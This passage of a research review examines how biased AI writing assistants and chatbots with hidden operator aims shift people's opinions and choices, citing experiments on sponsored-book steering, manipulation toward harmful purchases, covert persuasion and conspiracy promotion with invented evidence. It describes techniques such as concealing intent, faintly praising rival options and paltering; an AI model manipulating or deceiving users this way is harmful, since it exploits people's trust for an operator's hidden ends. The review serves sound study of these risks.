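Research on corrections offers one reason the debriefing might fail. In an experiment described in *Does truth matter to voters?*, people read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of a robbery, and later that police no longer did. Most participants could recall the correction when asked, yet many still used the original claim to explain other details of the story. The writers had even less help in correcting their views, because nobody had retracted the arguments they were shown. The cruelty of the death penalty is a real argument against it, and learning that an assistant favoured that argument does not make it false. A writer who wanted to compensate would have to guess which arguments a fair assistant would have offered instead. Williams-Ceci wonders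 whether a warning would work only if it appeared beside each suggestion.

### How suggested text might change a mind

The oldest explanation is that people come to hold a view by writing it down, as the essay writers did in Bem and McConnell's experiment. Williams-Ceci told Dolan of several ways this could happen. Writers may change their opinion to match what they wrote because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from what they wrote (self-perception). Or the arguments they wrote may be the first to come to mind when they answer the survey (biased scanning). The researchers did not design their experiments to distinguish between these mechanisms.

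Studies outside co-writing support the general idea. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), people who wrote from the opposite political perspective changed more than people who wrote from their own, both immediately and two to six weeks later. The quality of their arguments made no difference, which fits the view that the writing matters more than the evidence. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, a related study of memory, researchers altered people's own statements. When people failed to notice, 68% of their later answers matched the alteration.

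The explanation does not easily account for the people who accepted no text and shifted anyway, unless they wrote slanted sentences of their own. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think they did. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, playing back a recording of each session, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Interviewees said that when they paused to compose a thought, a finished sentence would appear and they would start judging it. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", one said. The logs fit this account. People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions.

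Once people are judging suggestions, the assistant can influence which topics they consider. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Even writers who disagreed with a suggestion could stay on its topic. One interviewee disliked a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal of it.

These odds overstate the assistant's effect because its suggestions continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone who started a sentence about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids most of this problem, and their topics still differed. The critical assistant's users wrote more about addiction and bullying, while the positive assistant's users wrote more about connecting with people around the world. So there is good evidence that suggestions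 direct what people write about. Whether writing about different topics is also what changes their opinions remains untested, and Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal.

They also propose that people absorb the AI's framing when they personalise its text. Interviewees shortened accepted sentences, swapped in their own words or added a personal story, but usually kept the main idea. One deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" and left the rest. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) supports part of this. Its 1,501 writers edited an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, yet readers who did not know the text's source formed different impressions from it than from the writers' own paragraphs, so editing did not remove all of the AI's influence on the text. But nobody has shown that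 people who personalise more of the text change their minds more, so this explanation has the least support.

### Advice and judgement

A biased chatbot can influence people who use it for advice, not just those who write with it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans consult a chatbot about obscure political topics and about how to divide a city's budget. The researchers had made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral, without telling participants. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education spending by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. People who recognised the bias shifted as much as people who didn't, while those who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. Both of these findings are correlations, because the researchers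 could not randomly assign who noticed the bias or who knew more about AI.

On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. Using a "neutral" chatbot as the baseline can therefore miss influence that both versions share.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied simpler judgements, where they could follow a bias from people into an AI and back. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers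 were inconsistent, and favouring the more common answer is a good way to predict inconsistent data.

Another 50 people then did the task with this network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% before they used the network to 61% in the last block of trials. People gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they were not just copying it. When a further group saw other people's answers instead, their judgements did not shift in this way. Part of the difference came from the network's stronger bias and part from people knowing that it was an AI.

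In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points. After 30 trials with it, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6. In a follow-up with five times as many trials, the average reached 5 points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

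The last experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After looking at these images, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share fell by about a percentage point. The difference between the groups is about 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13, so the images probably increased the choice of white men, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

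A developer who checks only whether advice makes people more accurate could miss changes like these. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a system that recommends answers with one that helps people examine hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but those who received recommendations settled for less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

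### Delay, strength of bias and pay

Neither the co-writing experiments, which measured opinions shortly after the writing, nor Glickman and Sharot tested how long their effects last. The effects of direct persuasion by AI fade considerably. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. If the shift from autocomplete faded by the same proportion, half a point would become about 0.07. More of the effect remains over shorter periods. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts that were still present after about two weeks, though in only 47 people. Someone who uses autocomplete at work would also see its suggestions every day, and no co-writing experiment has tested whether repeated small shifts add up or wear off.

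The bias in these experiments was also stronger than an ordinary product is likely to have. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong bias to test what such a tool could do if misused. GPT-3 tends to follow the writer's view, which suggests that an assistant without hidden instructions would often reinforce people's opinions instead of moving them all in the same direction. Even deliberate bias may not influence people reliably, since Fisher and colleagues described the autocomplete research up to 2024 as mixed, with some studies finding an influence and others none.

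Participants were mostly paid online workers with little at stake in what they wrote. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, warns that such workers have less reason than real users to check that a suggestion matches what they mean, so experiments may overestimate the influence of longer suggestions. This concern seems right for an essay that a person will sign and send to colleagues, but less serious for quick phone replies, which real users also write in a hurry.

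### Were the writers really unaware?

The evidence that people's opinions moved is better than the evidence that they failed to notice the assistant's bias. "Balanced and reasonable" combines two questions, and a writer who agrees with every suggestion may call the suggestions reasonable while knowing which side they favour. Asking people which side the assistant was on would be more informative.

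The question about influence has a similar problem. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" the writer's thinking and argument, and people may take this as asking whether they or the assistant controlled the writing. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees denied being influenced, reasoning that they had turned some suggestions down. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one critical suggestion after another because they "weren't wrong". This interviewee acknowledged the change of direction after watching the replay.

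Even when a group's average opinion has moved, most of the people who deny being influenced may be right. In the 2023 experiment, the positive assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by 10 percentage points, which could mean that it changed the minds of 10 people in every 100 and left the other 90 unaffected. Similarly, an average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that a quarter of the writers moved two points and the rest stayed where they were. To find out whether the people who changed were the ones who denied being influenced, researchers would have to compare each writer's change in opinion with that writer's answer about influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment recorded opinions before and after the writing, so its data could support that comparison.

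## Experiments with chatbots that have a hidden aim

An autocomplete tool can only suggest how a sentence might end, while a chatbot can recommend one thing, criticize another and answer objections. The chatbot's operator can also give it an aim in the system prompt, which the user never sees. In four sets of experiments published in 2025 and 2026, participants knew they were talking to an AI but did not know what the researchers had told it to achieve.

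The shopping experiments are the closest to commercial use. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to the AI summaries on its desktop search page in May 2025 and OpenAI began piloting adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Chatbot operators now have sponsors to satisfy, although placing an advert next to an answer differs from writing the answer to sell something.

### Choosing a book

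Salvi and colleagues had each shopper browse 5,495 real Kindle titles and choose one to receive afterwards. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books it displayed and marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, so a shopper who wasn't steered would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

About 400 people used each of the five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. In the other four, a chatbot fetched five books at a time and displayed the sponsored one first. The first chatbot described all the books neutrally. The second had instructions to steer shoppers towards the sponsored book. The third had the same instructions, but the researchers warned shoppers that it would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". The fourth had instructions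 to persuade shoppers without letting them notice.

| Version of the shop | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 pp |
| Persuading chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
| Persuading chatbot that hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

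Conversation alone made little difference. The neutral chatbot's sales rate for sponsored books was 4.4 percentage points higher than the search page's, which could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by another 34 percentage points. The researchers split the chatbot conversations among five models from five companies and found no significant differences between the models.

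The labels may have reduced the effect slightly, by an estimated 5.7 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The researchers ran the first three versions in January 2026 and the last two in February, so comparing the labelled chatbot with the unlabelled one assumes that participants were similar in both months.

#### What the detection score measures

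A shopper's detection score is the percentage of the books they said were favoured that were actually sponsored. A shopper who named two books, one of which was sponsored, scores 50%, and a shopper who reported no bias scores zero. The detection score in the table is the average across all shoppers.

When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% of shoppers reported bias, and 68% of the books they pointed out were sponsored. Multiplying the two figures gives about 10%, close to the published 9.5%. So the 9.5% is an average score across all shoppers, with those who reported no bias counted as zero.

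Even the 14.6% figure probably overstates how many people noticed the chatbot's bias. The search page's figures imply that about 12% of its users also reported bias, and those users were hardly better than chance at identifying which books it favoured. The chatbot that hid its intent therefore aroused little more suspicion than a search page, although it sold nearly twice as many sponsored books.

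The score can also be too low. Shoppers who saw the labels scored only 35.1%, even though every promoted book carried one. Many presumably knew that a book was sponsored but didn't think of the chatbot's advice as biased. Salvi and colleagues suspect something similar.

#### Why hiding the aim cost sales

Concealment more than halved the chatbot's effect, from 38.8 pp above the search page to 18.3 pp. The persuasion techniques found in the transcripts may explain the drop. The researchers had three language models label the techniques in every book description and counted a technique only when all three agreed. The openly persuading chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book and often linked it to the shopper's tastes. It added caveats to the other books 55 pp more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 pp more often. It rarely made claims that contradicted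 the catalogue.

Sponsored books sold best in conversations where the chatbot hedged about competing books or described them in flat terms. This is a correlation, because the experiment did not control when the model used each technique. When the model had to hide its intent, it almost stopped giving competing books flat descriptions, and it appealed to personal taste about half as often. Together with differences in wording and length, these changes statistically account for over 90% of the gap in sales between the two versions.

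An operator who wants a chatbot to go unnoticed may therefore have to accept weaker persuasion. But shoppers would struggle to object to a flat description of a rival book, because they do not know what a fair description would have included.

#### Standing by a steered choice

Shoppers could keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. Most took the dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions of the shop. Most shoppers can't have cared much which book they got, and people may be easier to steer when they care little about the result.

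The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. In the three versions with a persuading chatbot, the share of shoppers keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points from about 38%, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Some of them had chosen a book that nobody was promoting, so the loss among those with sponsored books may have been larger. If shoppers were equally likely to keep sponsored and unsponsored books at first, and only those with sponsored books changed their minds, then about 23 in every 100 shoppers with the openly persuading chatbot would have kept a sponsored book at first. About 18 of those 23, more than three quarters, would still have kept it after the debriefing.

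Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, but a simpler explanation is that the shoppers had little to regret. The sponsored book came from the same five search results as its rivals, so it probably suited the shopper about as well. A real sponsor might pay to promote a book that few people would otherwise want, and its buyers would have more to regret. Part of the drop also seems to come from a general dislike of sponsorship, because the share of shoppers who kept their book fell with the neutral chatbot too, by 3.2 percentage points, though that chatbot had barely affected what people chose.

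### Advice on purchases and personal problems

A sponsored novel does little harm, but in a smaller experiment, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the chatbot a harmful aim (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*). Their 233 participants, about half of them Chinese speakers, each worked through three imagined situations. Some decided on purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others dealt with personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

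Each situation came with one good option and three bad ones. For purchases, the bad options were a product with signs of being a scam, one over budget, and one with a subscription that would cost more in the end. For personal problems, they were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options out of 10, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

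A neutral version of the chatbot only tried to help. A second version had one of the bad options as its hidden target. Its instructions offered 100 points for that option, 50 for another bad one and none for the good one. A third version had the same target and a list of eleven manipulation techniques, including flattery, false urgency and guilt.

| | Neutral | Hidden target | Hidden target and techniques |
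|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: decisions that moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: people who mentioned being influenced | 0 of 40 | 5 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| Personal problems: decisions that moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: people who mentioned being influenced | 1 of 39 | 3 of 37 | 4 of 41 |

The table above follows the full results; the abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8% for the neutral chatbot. Moving to a harmful option includes switching from one bad option to another. Even with the neutral chatbot, over a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a harmful option, so the hidden target accounts for about 33 percentage points of the movement on purchases and 30 on personal problems.

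The ratings followed the same pattern. For purchases, the average rating of the target rose from 5.5 to 7.0 with the second version and hardly changed with the neutral chatbot. The good option's rating rose by one point with the neutral chatbot and fell by 0.6 with the second version.

The researchers read participants' answers to an open question about their overall impressions and counted those that mentioned a motive, such as a remark that the chatbot seemed to have an ulterior one. They did not ask about motives directly. This avoids planting the suspicion but misses suspicious participants who wrote about something else, so the counts are minimums. Sabour and colleagues also treat the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were unaware. Of the people who discussed purchases with the second version, 87% called it helpful. This is weaker evidence, because a customer can find a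 salesman helpful while knowing that he is on commission.

The techniques did not change more decisions. They may have made the chatbot easier to spot, but the difference, 11 people against 5, is too small to be sure. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. This conclusion goes slightly too far, because the second version was also instructed to consider each person's vulnerabilities, using the results of a personality questionnaire. An operator who only told a chatbot to favour a product might get a smaller effect.

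### Manipulative cues and success

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro, by Akbulut and colleagues, tested the role of technique on a much larger scale, with nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. Participants formed a view on a policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then talked to the model for at least five turns or, in the control group, read six cards that favoured one side.

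The researchers gave the model a covert goal in two conditions. Under "explicit steering", they also told it to use manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

Participants could also act on their final view with what they believed was real money. They could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake extra money on their chosen mix of funds, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table's percentages are calculated from the published counts. The rows on changed views include only people who started on the side the model or cards argued against.

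| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed people's stated views more than what they did with their money. On policy, it changed many people's positions, but the rise in donations was small enough to be due to chance. In finance, it clearly affected both views and the money people staked, though staking money shows confidence in a plan, not necessarily in the fund the model had recommended. In health, only explicit steering changed more people's preferences than the cards did, and neither form of steering led significantly more people to pay.

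The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to commit money to policy causes and supplements, for instance, but their existing views on these subjects were less likely to strengthen. Akbulut and colleagues combined all three experimental groups, including the people who only read cards, so these differences show how readily people in each country changed their views or parted with money, not how much the AI added. To learn whether Gemini is more persuasive in India, we would need to compare the gap between Gemini's effect and the cards' effect across countries.

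#### Why counting cues is a poor guide

On public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues. The share of people who changed sides rose by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a model's propensity to manipulate does not consistently predict how effective the manipulation is.

The researchers don't rule out a link between cues and belief change. Explicit steering worked better than non-explicit steering on both belief measures in the health conversations and on one of the two in the finance conversations. But they counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether extra cues caused those gains.

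The direction of the correlation also varied by cue. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. Appeals to fear or guilt may put people off, or the model may use them when someone is already resisting. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of cues tested.

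The counts are uncertain. Another language model did the counting, and its labels matched experts' labels 95% of the time on clear examples but matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time on borderline replies.

Another limitation is that the eight cues, which include guilt, false promises and false urgency, do not include faint praise for the alternatives, one of the book-shop chatbot's most effective tactics. A developer who searched transcripts for these cues could find almost nothing wrong with a chatbot that sells sponsored books by making the other books sound less appealing.

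Participants often missed the one-sidedness. The researchers asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the chatbot had given "a balanced and objective perspective". Although it had argued for one side throughout, its average rating on policy was 3.7 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering. In health, where it was least persuasive, its average was about 2.5. People may have resisted the health chatbot because they noticed its slant, but they also found it repetitive and unhelpful, which could explain both the low ratings and the weak persuasion.

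### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The hidden instruction can also include permission to lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person rated its truth from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. People could see which side the chatbot took, but not that the researchers had assigned it that side or that, in three of the four experiments, they had allowed it to invent evidence.

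The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the model debunked it. No group went without persuasion, so the most reliable figure is the gap between the two groups, about 26 points. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Its safeguards almost never stopped it from promoting a theory.

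Large changes in belief were more often towards the truth, which the averages do not show. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion more often made people think that a theory might have some truth to it.

#### How people rated the chatbots

In the first experiment, people rated the promoting chatbot higher than the debunking one for new information, 6.2 against 5.1 out of 10. They also found its arguments stronger and its manner less adversarial, and they judged the two about equally unbiased. The second experiment gave similar results. One reason may be that the participants already half-believed the theory, so the debunking chatbot contradicted them while the promoting one told them they might be right.

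These ratings are less robust than the changes in belief. When Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the model had followed its instructions, the debunking chatbot scored slightly higher on a combined rating. They do not explain the reversal. Neither result suggests that people rated a chatbot much lower for misleading them.

#### Correction and accuracy

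Everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot then read a notice that it had probably given them false information. A second chatbot went through the transcript with them and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

The debriefing in the autocomplete experiments had no such effect, perhaps because nobody retracted the assistant's arguments. Here the correction addressed the specific claims each person had just read, and it came within minutes from a chatbot that had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. Someone misled outside an experiment would not get a correction like this.

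In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o, which had previously been allowed to invent evidence, to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion now raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11. Promotion was weaker partly because GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often ending up arguing against it while laying out the facts. In the other conversations, promotion had nearly two thirds of the effect it had with the standard model. Participants were also about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two experiments, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single randomised experiment.

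The remaining effect came largely from paltering, the use of true statements chosen and arranged to mislead. In the first two experiments, too, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by about 11 points. Checking the accuracy of each claim separately would miss most of this persuasion.

The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 23 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 21 with Grok 4 and 16 with Gemini 3 Pro. The models that lied more were not more persuasive. An automated fact-check rated 89% of Gemini's supporting claims false, compared with 41% of Claude's. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

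GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models in the book-shop experiments, where it steered shoppers about as readily as the others. A safeguard against promoting falsehoods evidently does not necessarily stop a model from promoting a sponsor's book, which it can do without lying.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the same experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they were to share each one. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, though that rise could be chance, and had no clear effect with Gemini. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputation when they share something that may be false. Someone may therefore come to believe a theory without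 mentioning it where a friend could correct them.

### Assigned aims, paid attention and quick measurements

In all four sets of experiments, the researchers chose the chatbot's aim. The results show what a model can do when an operator gives it a hidden aim, but not how many operators do this, or whether a model would steer people without being told to. The neutral chatbots in the book shop and in Sabour and colleagues' experiment are slightly reassuring, since they moved participants much less towards the sponsored or harmful option. But the researchers had told Sabour's neutral chatbot to be unbiased, and a commercial operator might not give that instruction.

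The participants were also paid to be attentive. Sabour and colleagues required ten turns of conversation about each situation and gave a bonus to the 10% of participants whose dialogues were best and promptest. An ordinary customer who found a chatbot pushy could close the window after one reply. But a customer may also have used the same chatbot for months and come to trust it, and Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. We can't tell from single sessions with an unfamiliar chatbot which difference matters more.

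The researchers measured beliefs and choices within minutes of the conversation. Measuring them later is hard to do ethically when the persuasion is harmful. Costello and colleagues corrected everyone the same day, because following participants for a month would have left some of them believing a false conspiracy theory all that time. Choices like the one in the book shop are easier to follow up. Researchers could delay the debriefing and ask a few weeks later whether people had read the sponsored book and whether they had liked it.

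## Whether knowing the source or being warned protects people

Participants in the hidden-aim experiments all knew they were talking to an AI. Outside a laboratory, people often don't know this, such as when a campaign sends voters a text that a chatbot wrote. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have responded with rules or bills that would require senders to label AI-written text. These labels matter most if readers can't recognise AI writing without them.

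### Telling AI text from human text

People mostly can't tell AI-written text from human-written text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. Each pair contained two continuations of the same text, one by its human author and one by GPT-4o. Participants who received no feedback during the task answered correctly 55.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

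AI text is harder to detect in ordinary reading than in this test, where participants knew that an AI had written one passage in every pair and could compare the two. A voter has a single text and no particular reason to wonder who wrote it. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer models may be harder to detect. In earlier research that Milička and colleagues review, readers were worse at spotting text from GPT-3 than from its predecessor, GPT-2.

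The participants' errors came partly from wrong ideas about how AI writes. They found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time but tended to assume the more readable passage was the human one. They also expected AI to write stiffly, like a scientific or administrative document, which helped when the AI passage was the stiffer one and misled them when it wasn't. Without feedback, participants did worse than chance on answers they were completely sure of. Frequent AI users were no better at the task.

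Maurice Jakesch and Mor Naaman, who also worked on the autocomplete experiments, found a similar problem in a 2023 study with Jeffrey Hancock. Participants judged whether AI had written job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. Only some of the features they took as signs of AI writing actually were. Giving them feedback did not improve their accuracy.

Czech speakers did better when they saw the right answer after every pair. They scored 65.1% overall, and their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair. They stopped treating stiff writing as a sign of AI, and when they felt sure, they were usually right. But they still got about a third of the pairs wrong, and they practiced only on text from one model with one set of instructions, so the feedback might not help much with a different model or one told to write casually.

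People seem to recognize an AI more easily in a conversation than in a short passage. In an earlier experiment by Francesco Salvi and others, people debated either an AI or another person, and three in four of those who debated the AI identified it correctly, according to the American magazine Reason. But the AI accounts on Reddit went undetected by people who argue as a hobby.

### Source labels, statements of aim and general warnings

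Notices can give people quite different information. A source label ("an AI wrote this") informs people who hadn't noticed that the source was an AI. That would be new information for the voter, but the shopper in the book experiment already knew it.

The shopper needed a warning that stated the chatbot's aim, such as "this chatbot has instructions to sell you sponsored books". Usually only the operator can give that warning, and an operator who is hiding the aim does not want to.

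A school or government could issue a general warning, such as "chatbots can be instructed to persuade you," without relying on the chatbot's operator to be honest. But a shopper who hears it learns only that her chatbot might be trying to persuade her, and the warning applies equally to chatbots that aren't.

To notice that their own views have changed, people would need a record of what they thought before, like the one Wolfe and Williams kept for their students.

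### Labels on messages

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested source labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read one message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. On average, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale.

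Among people told that an AI wrote the message, 94.6% believed the label, as did 89.3% of those told that a human wrote it (the abstract gives 94.6% for both). In the group without a label, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. So most readers would not have worked out that an AI wrote the message without the label, yet the label made almost no difference to how far they moved. The AI-label and unlabelled groups differed by an estimated 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less persuasion with the label to 1.96 points more. The label could have removed nearly a fifth of the message's effect, but probably not more.

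The label's wording may have helped the AI, because "expert AI model" is more flattering than the "AI-generated" that a law might require. The messages also relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers may find credible whoever wrote them. A label would probably weaken a moving story about growing up poor more than it weakened these messages, because an AI can't have had that experience.

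Some earlier experiments did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But people can be persuaded by an argument they rate poorly, and Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings of political messages did not reliably predict their effect.

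### Arguing less with an AI

In a conversation, knowing the source may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino published with S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They covered matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were chatting with either an AI or another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite of whatever the person thought.

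People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI than when they thought they were talking to a human. They disagreed less openly, used "but" and "however" less, and gave fewer reasons for their own side. They were also persuaded more.

Tomaino thinks the first difference causes the second. Someone who prefers morning exercise and has to answer an objection will think of another reason to exercise in the morning, which strengthens her original view. People make that effort when they think they might win the argument, and participants in pilot studies rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said its position was hard-coded or that it couldn't truly hold an opinion.

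Further tests supported the explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner, and when they replaced the conversation with a message that participants couldn't answer. This last result fits Gallegos and colleagues' finding that their labels made no difference, since readers of a one-way message have nobody to argue with, whatever the label. Tomaino's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so the extra persuasion could be slight. The study also used a topic that few people care deeply about, when others exercise.

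Two other findings also suggest that knowing the source does not protect people. In Salvi's debates, Reason reports, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. This is only a correlation, and people who were conceding may have preferred to think that they had lost to a machine. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to messages opposing their views when they thought the messages came from an AI. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. That last belief is wrong when a chatbot has a hidden aim to persuade, and a source label does not correct it.

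### Experiments that found no difference, or the opposite

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue against the false beliefs of 955 people, who were told they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other unfounded beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% clearly thought it was a human, judging by their closing comments, and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

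Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected discussing a COVID-19 conspiracy theory to reduce belief in it more when people thought they were talking to an AI. Instead, belief fell by 7.1 points among those people and by 12.9 points among those who thought they were talking to a human.

| Experiment | Topic | Supposed human | More persuasive label |
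|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-discussed policies | Policy expert | No clear difference |
| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | Another participant | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | "Expert" | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Communication student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human |

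Some of the conflict between Tomaino's results and those of Boissin and colleagues may come from who the AI was compared with. People may argue with an expert as little as they do with an AI, because an expert, unlike another participant, doesn't look like someone they could win over. This would explain why participants in the study by Boissin and colleagues used connecting words typical of argument about equally often with an expert and with an AI.

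Differences in how much people argued back don't explain the COVID-19 result. Ballot and colleagues found no significant difference, though people argued slightly more with the AI. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounts for about two thirds of the gap in persuasion. But they gave those ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have influenced them. The researchers also suggest that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment, especially on health. If so, any result about AI labels could go out of date quickly.

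Part of the gap may come from excluding 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, roughly a third of those given the human label. The excluded people had started with similar beliefs, but suspicious people may be harder to persuade, and the AI-label group kept its suspicious members. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would reduce the average fall under the human label to about 8.8 points, only 1.7 more than under the AI label. In Gallegos and colleagues' data, dropping people who disbelieved their label had a similar but smaller effect, raising the human label's lead from 1.0 points to 1.8.

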